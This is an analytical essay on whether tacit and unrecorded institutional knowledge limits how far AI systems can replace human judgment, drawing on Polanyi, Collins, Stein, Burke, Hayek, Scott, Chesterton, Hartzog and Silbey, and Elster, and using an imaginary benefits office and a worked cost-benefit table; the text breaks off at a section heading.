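# Does tacit institutional knowledge limit how far AI can replace human judgment in institutions?

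## What institutions know and why some of it is unwritten

Courts, ministries, banks and firms run on written rules and on things their staff have learned by working there. A judge applies a statute but also has a sense of which excuses courts tend to accept. A bank lends under a credit policy, but a branch manager's opinion of the borrower may also affect the decision. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can take over some of this work. One objection to letting them is that a machine cannot learn what nobody can write down, and that this knowledge disappears when the people who have it leave. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have studied this problem, often without AI in mind, and they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

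An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, roles and practices that governs some activity, such as a court system or the medical profession. An *organisation* is a single body that puts those rules and roles into practice, such as one court or one hospital. Knowledge can be held at either level. If one court lost all its clerks, its way of scheduling hearings might be lost too, but the legal profession's sense of what makes a hearing fair would survive in every other court.

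Knowledge is *explicit* when someone has stated it in a form that others can use. It is *unrecorded* when someone could state it but nobody has written it down where a system can read it. It is *tacit* when people use it but cannot fully state it. A newcomer will find it hard to tell unrecorded knowledge from tacit knowledge, because neither is in the manual and experienced staff just seem to know both.

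Take an imaginary benefits office in a coastal town, whose caseworkers have become good at telling which odd-looking claims are genuine. Its manual contains the income limit, the list of acceptable documents and the deadline for appeals. It does not mention that the fish-processing plant pays seasonal workers in two lump sums, so that every March their bank statements resemble those of people hiding income, or that forty unrelated claimants share one address because the address is a hostel. Anyone in the office could add both facts in an afternoon. Other things would be much harder to add. An experienced caseworker hears a claimant contradict herself about dates and judges that she is flustered and honest. Asked why, the caseworker gives a reason or two that would fit plenty of liars equally well. The office also shares a feeling for how much irregularity to let pass before stopping someone's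 money, and no one has ever managed to turn it into a rule. (The example stipulates that the caseworkers are usually right. Real ones may not be.)

### Knowing more than one can tell

The best-known statement of the problem is by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". As Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, he was writing about faces, which we can pick out of a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi (1962) had already proposed an explanation in *Tacit Knowing*. A cyclist keeps her balance through many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole. She is aware of these acts only through their combined effect, and if she turns her full attention to them, she loses her balance. Polanyi saw the same pattern in medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease,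 but students have to learn to recognise it at the bedside, under a teacher.

This claim is only about what the skilled person can tell. Polanyi accepted that an outside investigator might find out some of what the performer cannot say. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. He thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every fragment must still discover the knack of combining them, but he did not think they were useless. So even though the caseworker can't explain her judgment, a researcher with recordings of a thousand interviews might be able to find the cues she uses.

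Polanyi also argued much more broadly that all knowledge ultimately relies on tacit understanding, because a statement is useless to anyone who does not understand it. If a manual excuses claimants who miss an appointment for "good reason", its readers must know what a good reason is, and any examples it gave would also need interpreting. This seems right about human readers, but it does not show that a task can't be automated. The same argument applies to the income limit, which a simple program can check without understanding anything.

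The sociologist Harry Collins, who came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, divides tacit knowledge more finely. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* separates it into three kinds according to what keeps people from stating it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, he says he is ready to defend the classification to the end.

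*Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping it secret, or does not realise that another person needs to be told. A court clerk may know that one judge refuses to read papers without an index, and never mention it because she assumes every lawyer knows. The term "unrecorded knowledge" covers nearly the same thing. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill. One of Polanyi's examples is a hospital doctor tapping a patient's chest and listening. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in the community's life. Collins's example is a master baker. He says a machine can do much of the baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the people who make and eat bread. The institutional equivalent is a profession's sense of what counts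 as a reasonable delay or an honest mistake, or the benefits office's sense of how much irregularity to tolerate.

Only collective knowledge is a serious candidate for knowledge that cannot be stated. Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He says nobody can do this for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from present understanding will not get there. He says this is not a prophecy, and that some genius may explain the social tomorrow. He also insists that the three kinds usually occur together in a single activity, so the caseworkers' skill is not wholly collective just because one part of it is.

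Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, does not accept that collective tacit knowledge exists. He objects that Collins's evidence for collective facts involves only social interaction. If he is right, the caseworkers may share only similar habits that they learned from one another. It would then be less clear why a system that observed enough individual behaviour would miss anything.

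### How an organisation can know what no member knows

Regardless of that dispute, an organisation can, in a more ordinary sense, hold knowledge that none of its members has. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter explained this through routines, the regular ways several people get something done together. In *Skills*, a chapter of their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, they proposed that routines are to an organisation what skills are to a person. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, they held that knowledge ultimately resides in individuals, but that firms "remember by doing". Each member knows her own part and the cue that starts it, but the combination exists only while people keep performing it.

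Suppose that the receptionist at a benefits office puts forms from the hostel in a separate tray. One caseworker empties the tray on Tuesdays, because she visits the hostel that day anyway. The payments clerk, for unrelated reasons, processes stoppages on Wednesdays. As a result, a hostel resident whose post went astray gets a visit before his payments stop. Nobody planned this safeguard and nobody in the office could report it, so all three could describe their jobs accurately in interviews without mentioning it. Someone could still find it by tracing the path of the forms, so this knowledge is unrecorded and has no single owner, but it need not be tacit in Polanyi's sense.

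Levitt and March (1988) add a reason why such safeguards are fragile. Routines pass on lessons without the history behind them, so people can keep performing a useful step without knowing what it prevents. A consultant who asks what the separate tray is for will get no good answer and may well abolish it. Becker and colleagues (2005) also describe many routines as periodically or almost always in flux, so a careful record of how the office works will start to go out of date as soon as someone finishes it.

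In *The Firm as a Distributed Knowledge System*, Tsoukas (1996) argues for a stronger thesis, that no single agent can fully specify in advance which practical knowledge will be relevant, or when and where. On this view, even interviewing everybody would not capture all that the office knows, because some of that knowledge forms only when a new kind of claim arrives and the staff work out together how to deal with it.

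### Hard and soft information

Economists who study banks draw a different distinction, between hard and soft information. Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, sets out to explain why large banks that take over small ones then lend less to small businesses, even though the loans they drop seem on average to have been worth making. He argues that such lending depends on *soft* information, which only the person who produced it can directly verify. A loan officer who has dealt with a company's president for years may come to believe that he is honest and prudent, but she can't prove it to her superiors with any document in the credit file. Mortgage decisions rest mainly on *hard* information, such as the income on the borrower's tax returns, which anyone at head office can check. Stein has written that his idea of soft information follows Friedrich Hayek's account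 of local knowledge, the knowledge of particular circumstances held by the person on the spot.

Soft information is not quite the same as tacit knowledge, because the person who holds it can put it into words, but others can't verify it. The loan officer can write "this man is honest", but so could an officer who merely wanted a bigger lending budget. Likewise, a caseworker in the benefits office can note that she believed the claimant, but an auditor who reads the note has no way to check it.

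Stein's model also bears on whether people gather such information in the first place. Give a manager two units of capital and two projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. Write *g*(1) and *g*(2) for the output of a good project that receives one or two units, and *b*(1) for a bad project that receives one. A manager who knows nothing puts one unit in each and can expect *g*(1) + *b*(1). A manager who has done the research moves both units to the good project whenever the two differ, which happens half the time, and expects [*g*(2) + *g*(1) + *b*(1)]/2. The value of finding out is the difference:

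[*g*(2) − *g*(1) − *b*(1)]/2

The gain from the manager's research is positive as long as two units of capital in a good project produce more than one unit in each project. But she can count on that gain only if she controls the money. If head office can move the capital elsewhere and she cannot prove what she has learned, some of her research goes to waste, so she does less of it. Stein was writing about capital, but extrapolating the model to the benefits office suggests that caseworkers who no longer decide claims would have less reason to learn which ones are genuine.

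Stein noted in 2000 that credit scoring was already turning some soft information about small businesses into hard information. But *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a 2026 field study of small-business lending, still describes soft information as difficult to codify and observes that many lenders continue to rely on loan officers.

### The argument and its premises

People who want to keep AI out of such jobs, or slow its arrival, can use all this to argue roughly as follows.

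1. The existing arrangement holds useful knowledge.
2. That knowledge, or an important part of it, cannot be stated.
3. AI systems learn only from what someone has recorded.
4. Losing the knowledge is costly and hard to undo.
5. Therefore organisations should limit substitution.

*Substitution* means that an AI system makes a decision a person used to make, while *assistance* means that the person still makes it with the system's help. Software that flags claims with missing documents assists the caseworker, but software that stops the payment by itself replaces her in that decision. The distinction is less clear in practice. If a caseworker must clear two hundred flagged claims a day and accepts nearly every recommendation without reading it, she makes the decisions only formally.

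Premise 2 covers less than its defenders often assume, because much of what AI systems lack has simply not been written down. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes general-purpose AI agents at the internet company Yahoo that could draw on public programming practice but not on the company's own procedures and conventions. His remedy was to write the missing knowledge down as 87 structured instructions for the agents. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. These are staff impressions of their own employer's system, and they are little evidence of whether the agents' work became more correct. Still, they suggest that an organisation can record a useful amount of its knowledge once it has a reason to try.

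The word "recorded" in premise 3 is ambiguous, because an organisation may have an enormous record of its decisions without any record of the rule behind them. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what a model can learn from records of decisions. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including law, mathematics and journalism, along with real verdicts on them, such as whether an examiner granted a patent or a conference accepted a paper. They then tried to predict the verdicts, first using the best checkable measures and written criteria they could find, and then using a model trained directly on the texts and verdicts. The trained model did better in every field. The shortfall of the written criteria was small in law, where they captured at least 85% of what was predictable, and largest in peer review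 and creative writing. It also tended to grow with the number of people involved in the judgment. The researchers call this pattern consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but they decline to claim that the shortfall is tacit knowledge.

If the result holds up, premise 3 can be true while the argument fails, because a system may learn from recorded decisions what nobody could put into words. It is unclear how much this helps the benefits office. Its database contains claims and outcomes but not the claimant's voice on the telephone, and the outcomes include the caseworkers' mistakes.

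The conclusion also needs a comparison that the premises don't include. A system might misjudge flustered claimants but pay everyone else three weeks sooner, and premises 1 to 4 don't establish which office is better.

Writers also tend to confuse three conclusions. The first is that AI *cannot* do the job, which is a claim about capability that a better system could refute. The second is that organisations *should not yet* give AI the job. This is a judgment about risk, and it can be correct even if the system would have done well, provided that nobody can tell beforehand and a mistake would be hard to reverse. The third is that a person *ought* to do the job whatever AI can do. Premises 1 to 4 do not support this conclusion. Someone who believes that only a human should send another to prison will not change her mind on learning that an AI has all of a judge's tacit knowledge.

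The main positions in the debate differ over which premises they accept. Defenders of inherited arrangements rely on premises 1 and 2, and rely heavily on premise 4, since the case for going slowly is much weaker if an office can rehire its caseworkers when things go wrong. Reformers dispute premise 1. They point out that an old arrangement may hold prejudice and bad habits along with knowledge, or may hold knowledge that officials use badly. Those who expect AI to make unwritten knowledge transferable, so that an organisation can separate it from the people who have it, dispute premise 3 and the word "cannot" in premise 2. Another group thinks the whole argument addresses the wrong question. In their view, people keep these jobs because someone must have the authority to decide and must answer for the decision, and that would remain so even if software could spot a genuine claim as reliably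 as the best caseworker.

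## The case for caution: inherited arrangements hold knowledge nobody can state

The case for going slowly with AI applies a much older argument about political reform. An arrangement that works may have a *hidden function*, something useful it does that nobody has ever listed among its purposes. A reformer who compares the arrangement with a proposed replacement won't know to count this function, so the replacement will look better than it is.

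### Burke and the writers after him

Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), attacked the French National Assembly for beginning its reforms with wholesale abolition. He thought government was an experimental science that nobody could work out from general principles. It needs more experience than any person can gain in a lifetime, he argued, partly because the effects of a measure can take so long to appear. A measure that does harm at first may turn out well, and one that starts well may end badly. He also thought that a state's prosperity could depend on "obscure and almost latent causes" that look unimportant. So he wanted people to use "infinite caution" in pulling down any arrangement that had worked tolerably for ages.

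Burke's argument for trusting old habits over fresh thinking is roughly that they draw on more experience. Each person's "private stock of reason" is small, so people do better to use what nations have accumulated over many generations. He used "prejudice" to mean a settled opinion that people hold without having worked out the reasons for it. He believed that thoughtful people who examined an old prejudice would usually find wisdom in it. Even then he would have kept the prejudice along with the reason, because habit moves people to act and guides them in an emergency, when there is no time to think.

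Burke also noticed that reformers compare an old institution, whose faults anyone can see, with an untried scheme, whose faults have not had a chance to appear. A minister does this when he compares a benefits office he has visited with a vendor's description of its replacement. Burke was still open to reform, but he thought it took far more skill to keep the useful parts of an old establishment and fit new parts to them than to abolish it and start again.

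The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had a different reason for distrusting central designers. He was writing about economic planning and the local knowledge that Stein later drew on. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows that a machine is standing idle. Hayek thought this knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. The planner would therefore have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

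Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" is mainly about knowledge of current local facts, though people often cite it in defence of old arrangements. In Hayek's example of a shipper, the knowledge may be only two days old, and the argument would apply equally if the shipper had entered the trade last month. By the same argument, an AI system that received the local facts as they changed would be as well placed as the person on the spot. Hayek's point counts against a single model at head office that has only database fields to work from, but less against a system that also reads the caseworkers' notes.

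Hayek's defence of old arrangements comes from his later work. His 1945 essay had described the spread of knowledge through a society as an example of what he would later call *spontaneous order*, an order that nobody designed. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he developed the idea much further and applied it to rules of conduct. He argued that groups that happened to adopt helpful rules did better, and the rules spread, so people may follow a useful rule even though none of them knows what it does.

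The philosopher Michael Oakeshott reached a similar conclusion by looking at how people learn. His 1947 essay *Rationalism in Politics* separates technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules and learn from a book, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use and which they learn by working beside someone who has it. A cookery book contains technical knowledge, but someone who has only the book cannot yet cook. This is close to Polanyi's view, but Oakeshott applied it to politics. He argued that the reformers he called rationalists thought all knowledge was technical, so they believed that writing down an institution's rules captured everything about it.

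James Scott, a political scientist, supplied the best-known case studies in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In one, German foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted a single species in straight rows, which made the timber easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second did badly because the clearing had removed undergrowth and wildlife that kept the soil fertile, which nobody had included in the accounts. The damage took about a century to become clear. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical local skill that such schemes ignore, and he described similar failures in Soviet collective farming and Tanzania's resettlement of its villagers. He thought simplification led to disaster only in combination with planners who had excessive faith in their own designs, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. A ministry that automates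 an office in a country with a free press and working courts does not meet all of these conditions.

Perhaps the clearest example comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc, a staple root in the Amazon, releases cyanide. Communities there scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the pulp to stand for a couple of days before baking it. Boiling the root is much quicker. It removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate symptoms, but leaves enough poison to cause illness after years of eating. A clever cook who tried shortcuts would therefore conclude that most of the work was pointless, and by the time anyone fell ill, they would have little reason to connect the illness with the cooking. Henrich argues that people are safer if they copy the whole procedure, even though they can't say what most of the steps are for. He adds that Europeans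 took the plant to Africa without the procedure, and that chronic poisoning has remained a problem there.

### How a practice outlives its reason

These writers rely, more or less openly, on the same mechanism, which resembles natural selection. Its four steps are variation, trial, retention and forgetting. Twenty imaginary benefits offices can illustrate them.

A letter to a claimant comes back undelivered. Some offices stop the claimant's payments at once, some write again, and some telephone. Nobody has studied the question, and the variation comes mostly from who was running each office when the problem first arose. Then an office that stops payments at once leaves a sick man without money for six weeks, a newspaper reports it, and the manager resigns. Nothing like this happens at the offices that telephone. Over the next few years the other offices start telephoning too, and new staff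 learn to do it as part of the job. Once everyone who remembers the newspaper story has retired, no one can say what the calls achieve, though they take up four hours a week.

Nobody ever needed to understand why telephoning worked. The staff may even have a wrong theory, such as that the calls are meant to keep the address list up to date. The practice ends up reflecting a lesson that none of the current staff has learned. Levitt and March showed why such routines are fragile, and selection explains why they might be worth keeping.

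Inherited arrangements are worth keeping only if selection has taken place, which requires three things. There must have been different practices to choose between. The consequences must have reached the people who chose, or someone who could overrule them. And conditions must have stayed similar for long enough that past lessons still apply. Manioc processing does well on all three, since families eat their own cooking and the chemistry of the root does not change. A government office does worse, mainly on the second. When it wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant suffers and the office may never hear of it, so a practice can survive there for decades because it is convenient for the staff.

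So the age of a practice is some evidence that it is useful, and the strength of that evidence depends on who would have suffered if the practice were useless. Burke did not consider who would have suffered. He observed that Europe had been flourishing before the Revolution, admitted that he could not say how much of this was due to its old manners and opinions, and presumed that their effect had been good on the whole. But a prosperous country can have harmful customs, and its prosperity does not show which customs are harmful.

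### Fences that nobody built

The popular form of the argument comes from the English essayist G. K. Chesterton, who in 1929 imagined a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser one answers that this is the reason he can't, and tells him to find out what the fence is for. Once he knows, he may be allowed to remove it.

This is good advice about fences. They take money and effort to build, so whoever put one up presumably had a reason, and there may be a record of it or a neighbour who remembers. Many institutional rules are like this. If a court requires two signatures on every payment, somebody decided that it should, and the court's archive may show that an embezzlement prompted the decision.

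But Chesterton's rule fits many practices poorly because nobody planned them. Nobody designed the manioc procedure as a defence against cyanide, and no one in the twenty offices decided that telephoning would protect the sick. A reformer who must discover a practice's original purpose before changing it can never change one that had none. If she may instead remove any practice that had no original purpose, she will remove the ones Henrich and Hayek most wanted to protect. She can't decide from the history of a practice that grew by accident, so she has to find out what it does now, by watching it closely or by suspending it somewhere and seeing what happens.

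Chesterton's rule also allows more reform than the people who quote it sometimes suggest. Learning why a fence is there may reveal the best reason to remove it. The second signature may guard against a kind of cheque fraud that ended when the court stopped using cheques. Or the fence may have served its builder at everyone else's expense, like a licensing rule that an established trade obtained to keep out competitors. In such cases the reformer has passed Chesterton's test. Some caution is still warranted, because a fence can acquire uses its builder never thought of. For example, the clerk who gives the second signature may have become the only person who reads the whole file.

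The search for latent wisdom can also mislead, because an ingenious person can think up a hidden function for almost anything. Burke remarked that people who look for the wisdom in an old prejudice seldom fail to find it. He meant this as a recommendation, but it is also a reason to be wary. A defender of an old arrangement should be able to say what would go wrong without it, and roughly how soon, so that someone can check.

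Outsiders can also discover what practitioners cannot state, as Polanyi allowed. Chemists eventually found the cyanide in manioc, so anyone who wants to change the traditional procedure can now measure the poison left in the food. A shortcut that leaves none is safe. Before that discovery, it was sensible to copy every step. People can relax this kind of caution as they learn more.

### Hartzog and Silbey's three charges against AI

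The most widely read application of such ideas to AI is *How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025). They start from the sociology of institutions, and their emphasis differs from Burke's. They most value the ability of courts, universities and the press to change slowly while keeping people's trust, and they think this depends on the people inside, who hand down know-how, argue about the rules and sometimes refuse to go along. They call AI systems, including chatbots, predictive systems and automated decision systems, "a death sentence for civic institutions", and they say that using these systems as designed is enough to cause the damage.

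Hartzog and Silbey first argue that AI erodes expertise. Because the output looks accurate, they say, staff hand over tasks that used to exercise their judgment, and their skill fades. When the system seems good enough, managers under financial pressure replace the staff. Employees then no longer teach the job to their successors, adapting it to new conditions along the way. Hartzog and Silbey think the institution loses even when the system is right, because its people become less skilled and less valued. When the system is wrong, someone has to find and repair the mistakes, or they spread. They base the claim that skill fades on early research, including a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. The survey is some evidence of less practice, but workers' reports about their own effort do not show that an institution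 has lost an ability it needs.

They add that AI "can only look backwards", because it depends on the data it receives, and that it rarely produces original ideas. This claim about capability describes only the systems they had in view in 2025. A narrower version holds up better. However capable a system is, someone or something has to collect the information it uses, and in many offices that is done by the people whose jobs are at risk. If the fish-processing plant changes its pay dates, the office finds out because a caseworker asks a puzzled claimant. A system could ask too, but somebody would have to think of giving it that task.

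The second charge is that AI short-circuits decisions. An organisation that installs a system also adopts the moral choices of the people who built it, and these are hard to see afterwards. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of a filter that decides which medical bills an insurer will pay. The patient learns that her costs have gone up, but not whether there was a good reason. Staff who cannot see a rule cannot question it, make an exception to it or work to change it, so the rule becomes fixed. Hartzog and Silbey think AI in the courts threatens the rule of law itself. They imagine a tax authority that demands $100,000 in back taxes because its AI system found that the taxpayer owed the money, but cannot explain how the system reached that result. The taxpayer is given no reasons she could contest and cannot know whether her neighbour would receive the same bill.

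Replacing human judgment with AI also removes people who might have objected. The article's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a computer warning of an American missile attack and, against orders, did not pass it on to his superiors. He was right, because the system had malfunctioned. His case is perhaps the article's best illustration of a hidden function, because an organisation chart would show officers passing information upwards but not that each of them has a chance to disbelieve it. An engineer who automated the chain to save time would remove those chances without noticing that they had existed. One case cannot show how often officials use them well, and an officer may also disbelieve a true warning.

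The third charge is that AI isolates people. An employee who takes her questions to a chatbot talks less with colleagues, and the chatbot tends to agree with her. Hartzog and Silbey argue that people who rarely deal with disagreement get worse at it, and become less patient with colleagues and with the roles and rules that let different people work together. They cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that creates extra work for whoever receives it. Of those who had received it from a co-worker, 54% thought the sender less creative, 49% less reliable and 42% less trustworthy. But these figures are about careless use, and colleagues who send bad work without AI probably lose respect too. If Collins is right that people acquire collective tacit knowledge by taking part in a community, newcomers who learn the job mainly from a machine may never acquire the shared sense of what is reasonable,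 even if every answer they receive is correct.

The article's main example of the damage is the United States' Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which in 2025 used AI to analyse government data and automate agencies' work. Hartzog and Silbey say that DOGE ignored human experts and eliminated roles whose holders could have resisted bad decisions. This is awkward evidence for their thesis that AI damages institutions even when nobody intends it. DOGE's leaders set out to shrink the agencies, and it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the software and how much from the people who had chosen that goal. A better test would be an office that adopted AI with good intentions and enough money but still deteriorated.

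Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the article for the online law journal Jotwell in April 2026, is sympathetic but doubts that AI started the trouble. He thinks commitment to institutional roles and hierarchies had been weakening for years, citing the *New York Times* in 2020, when news reporters revolted against the editor of the separate opinion pages and the publisher gave way. On this account, AI speeds up a decline that had other causes, and an institution that refused AI would still decline, but more slowly.

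Hartzog and Silbey are also not entirely clear about how much they want to forbid. They describe AI as a poison pill for institutions "even in its most optimal deployments", which would rule out even a careful trial. Two other scholars, Schmitz and Bryson, would allow AI in a bureaucracy only where a human remains accountable and the staff can verify that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such safeguards rarely survive in organisations whose members are under pressure to save money and finish quickly. But in their conclusion they warn against "ubiquitous and indiscreet deployment" and ask for firm rules, with outright bans on practices such as facial recognition surveillance. This milder position is easier to defend, because the pressure they describe is a reason to make safeguards binding but does not show that binding safeguards would fail.

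The selection mechanism raises a more specific worry related to their second charge. When twenty offices each handle returned letters in their own way, a bad practice harms one town, and the other nineteen provide a comparison. If a ministry installs one system in all twenty, that variation disappears. The system may well start with a better practice than most of the offices had, but if it has a fault, every office will share it, and nobody will have another office to compare with. A system trained to imitate past decisions might even preserve the inherited practice while ending the process that produced it. The ministry could guard against this fairly easily by leaving a few offices as they are or running different systems in different places.

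### What caution is worth over ten years

A small calculation with invented numbers helps show what the right level of caution depends on. In it, a ministry can save 10 a year by replacing an office with an AI system. There is a 10% chance that the office performs a hidden function, worth 50 a year, that the system would not. The ministry looks ten years ahead and does not discount, so a saving in the tenth year counts as much as one in the first.

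If the ministry replaces the office at once and cannot go back, it saves 100 over the ten years, but it also loses 500 if the office had a hidden function. The expected value is 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50. The ministry could instead run the system alongside the office for a one-year trial. The trial saves nothing that year, but it is assumed to reveal whether the office has a hidden function. The ministry then replaces the office only if it has none, so the expected value is 0.9 × 90 = 81. The last row below covers a ministry that replaces the office immediately but notices any harm and restores the office after one year.

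| Policy | No hidden function (90% likely) | Hidden function (10% likely) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace at once, irreversibly | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| One-year trial, then decide | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Replace at once, reverse after a year if there is harm | 100 | −40 | 86 |

The trial is worth 31 more than irreversible replacement because it gives up a year's savings to avoid a small chance of a large, permanent loss. This is the main valid point in the case for caution. But if the ministry can notice the harm and undo it within a year, replacing at once is better than the trial, because the mistake costs little and the savings start immediately. More generally, if noticing and reversing the harm takes *T* years, replacing at once is worth 90 − 4*T*, which beats the trial if *T* is less than two and a quarter years.

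Hartzog and Silbey's charges can be read as reasons to expect a large *T*. If skills fade with disuse, the office will be harder to restore the longer the ministry waits. If the people who would have objected have left, the ministry may take longer to notice that anything is wrong. These are claims about how organisations behave, which can be tested against evidence but don't follow from the fact that some knowledge is tacit.

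A trial helps only if it can detect the hidden function. Burke warned about schemes that begin well, and the forestry Scott describes would have passed a one-year trial, or even a thirty-year one. Suppose the hidden function in our example matters only in a crisis, when it is worth 500, and that each year has a 10% chance of a crisis. The function is still worth 50 a year on average, but a one-year trial now has only a 10% chance of revealing it. The trial's expected value falls from 81 to 48.6, slightly less than that of irreversible replacement, because the ministry has given up a year's savings and learned almost nothing. If it could restore the office after the first crisis, replacing it at once would be worth about 64. A ministry that suspects such a function should design its trial differently, for example by running the files from an old crisis through the system.

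Permanent refusal comes last in every version so far. It protects the hidden function, but it gives up the savings in the nine cases out of ten where there is nothing to lose, and the ministry never learns which case it was in. Refusing beats both replacing at once and running the trial if replacement is irreversible, a trial would miss the function nine times out of ten, and the function is worth more than 110 a year on average. This is close to how Horwitz reads Hartzog and Silbey. Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, answered them by asking what they were comparing AI with. Horwitz contrasts this ordinary cost-benefit reasoning with a precautionary approach suited to a catastrophic and irreversible threat. That approach may be right for a country's whole court system. It is much harder to justify for one benefits office among twenty, where the ministry can try the system in a single town,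 keep the old caseworkers on the payroll for a while, and see who stops getting paid.

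## The case against deference: old arrangements can be flawed

The imaginary benefits offices began telephoning because stopping payments immediately had ended one manager's career. Critics of deference accept that useful practices sometimes spread this way, but they argue that a practice's survival does not show that it is useful, because useless and harmful practices survive too.

A practice's long survival is stronger evidence that it is useful when offices tend to drop useless practices. Suppose that half of all new office practices are useful, and that 90% of the useful ones are still in use thirty years later. If only 10% of the useless ones last that long, a thirty-year-old practice has a 90% chance of being useful. But if offices seldom drop useless practices, and 80% of them last thirty years, the chance is 53%, barely above the 50% for a new practice.

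### Elster's demand for a feedback loop

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster attacked the habit of explaining institutions by the good they do. He thought anyone who explains a practice by a hidden benefit has to show five things: the practice produces the effect, the effect benefits some group, the people who keep the practice up did not intend the effect, the group does not realise where the benefit comes from, and the benefit causes the practice to continue through a feedback loop that runs through the group's behaviour. Writers often establish the benefit and take the loop for granted.

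Suppose long queues at a benefits office deter some fraudsters. That benefit explains why the queues exist only if it somehow leads the office to keep them. The office is probably just short of staff. In that case, there is no reason to think the queues are useful on balance, because they would exist even if they mostly deterred honest people.

Elster thought that hardly any human institution had a loop of this kind, so he rejected nearly all such explanations. Jackson (2002), in *Functional Explanation in Economics*, finds this too strict and points out that learning can supply the loop, because people may discover an unplanned benefit and keep the practice for its sake. This seems right, but it gives only limited support to the case for caution, because once people have noticed a benefit, somebody can usually say what it is. The argument for deferring to wisdom that nobody can state needs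 practices whose benefit nobody noticed, and Elster's demand is hardest to meet for those practices.

Jackson also describes an older difficulty, which is that even if an institution performs a function, another arrangement might perform it equally well. Telephoning protects claimants who are ill, but a system that checked hospital admissions before stopping a payment might also protect them.

### What else keeps a practice alive

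Sometimes a practice survives because everyone has adapted to it. The economist Paul David popularized this idea in 1985 with the history of the QWERTY keyboard. Typewriter makers in the 1870s arranged the keys partly to stop the metal type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, offices bought machines that their typists could use, and new typists learned whatever layout the offices had. Jamming later stopped being a problem, but by then nobody could gain by switching alone. Economists use the term *path dependence* when an early and possibly accidental choice determines what people do long afterwards. David believed that typists had ended up with an inferior keyboard. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990, arguing that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was weak and came partly from tests connected with its inventor. Whoever is right about keyboards, a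 practice that is useful mainly because others follow it can last whether or not it is the best one.

Other practices survive because they suit people with the power to keep them. Douglass North, an economic historian, argued in 1990 that formal rules mostly serve whoever had the bargaining power to make them. One of his examples is the Mesta, a guild of Spanish sheep owners that lasted for more than five centuries. In return for revenue, the Crown let its members drive their flocks across the country, which left farmers with little reason to improve land that sheep might trample.

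In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer an explanation for why the losers from such an arrangement don't simply pay the winners to give it up. Rulers fear that economic change will create rivals, and once they have lost power, nobody can hold the new rulers to a promise of compensation. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Francis I of Austria, who opposed railways because he feared they would bring revolution. On this account, a harmful arrangement can survive even when everyone involved understands the harm.

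Workers, as well as kings, can benefit from flawed arrangements. *Institutions, functions, purposes* (2008) gives the example of "featherbedding" on nineteenth-century railroads, work rules that reflected the interests of workers who resisted their employers. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson based a theory of national decline on such protections. A small group organises easily when each member stands to gain a lot, while members of the public seldom organise because each loses only a little. Such groups form slowly and rarely disband, so a country that stays peaceful for a long time accumulates them and the rules they have won. Olson used this to explain why West Germany and Japan, where dictatorship and defeat had destroyed many such groups, grew faster after 1945 than Britain did. Countries recovering from ruin tend to grow quickly anyway, which weakens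 his evidence. But if Olson was right, the long calm that Burke counted in an institution's favour is also a reason to suspect that the institution serves a small group at the public's expense.

Reformers can abuse this kind of explanation too. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster criticised Marxists who assumed that every institution in a capitalist society survives because it serves capitalism. He complained that they could always rescue the claim by changing the period over which they counted the benefits. Whether someone says that a licensing rule survives because it protects clients or because it protects lawyers' incomes, she has to show how that benefit keeps the rule in force.

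Long acceptance is also poor evidence that people approve of an arrangement. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described how people hide opinions that would get them into trouble. Suppose that all ten caseworkers in an office privately think one of its rules is harmful. One will say so regardless of what the others do. Two will speak once two colleagues have spoken, and the other seven will speak once three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine colleagues have, respectively. The first caseworker complains, nobody joins her, and the manager concludes that nine out of ten support the rule. Now suppose one of the two who were waiting for two colleagues becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She speaks, the other joins her, and the rest follow one at a time until all ten have objected, although nobody's opinion of the rule has changed. Kuran used this mechanism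 to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell in 1989.

### When many judges are wiser than one

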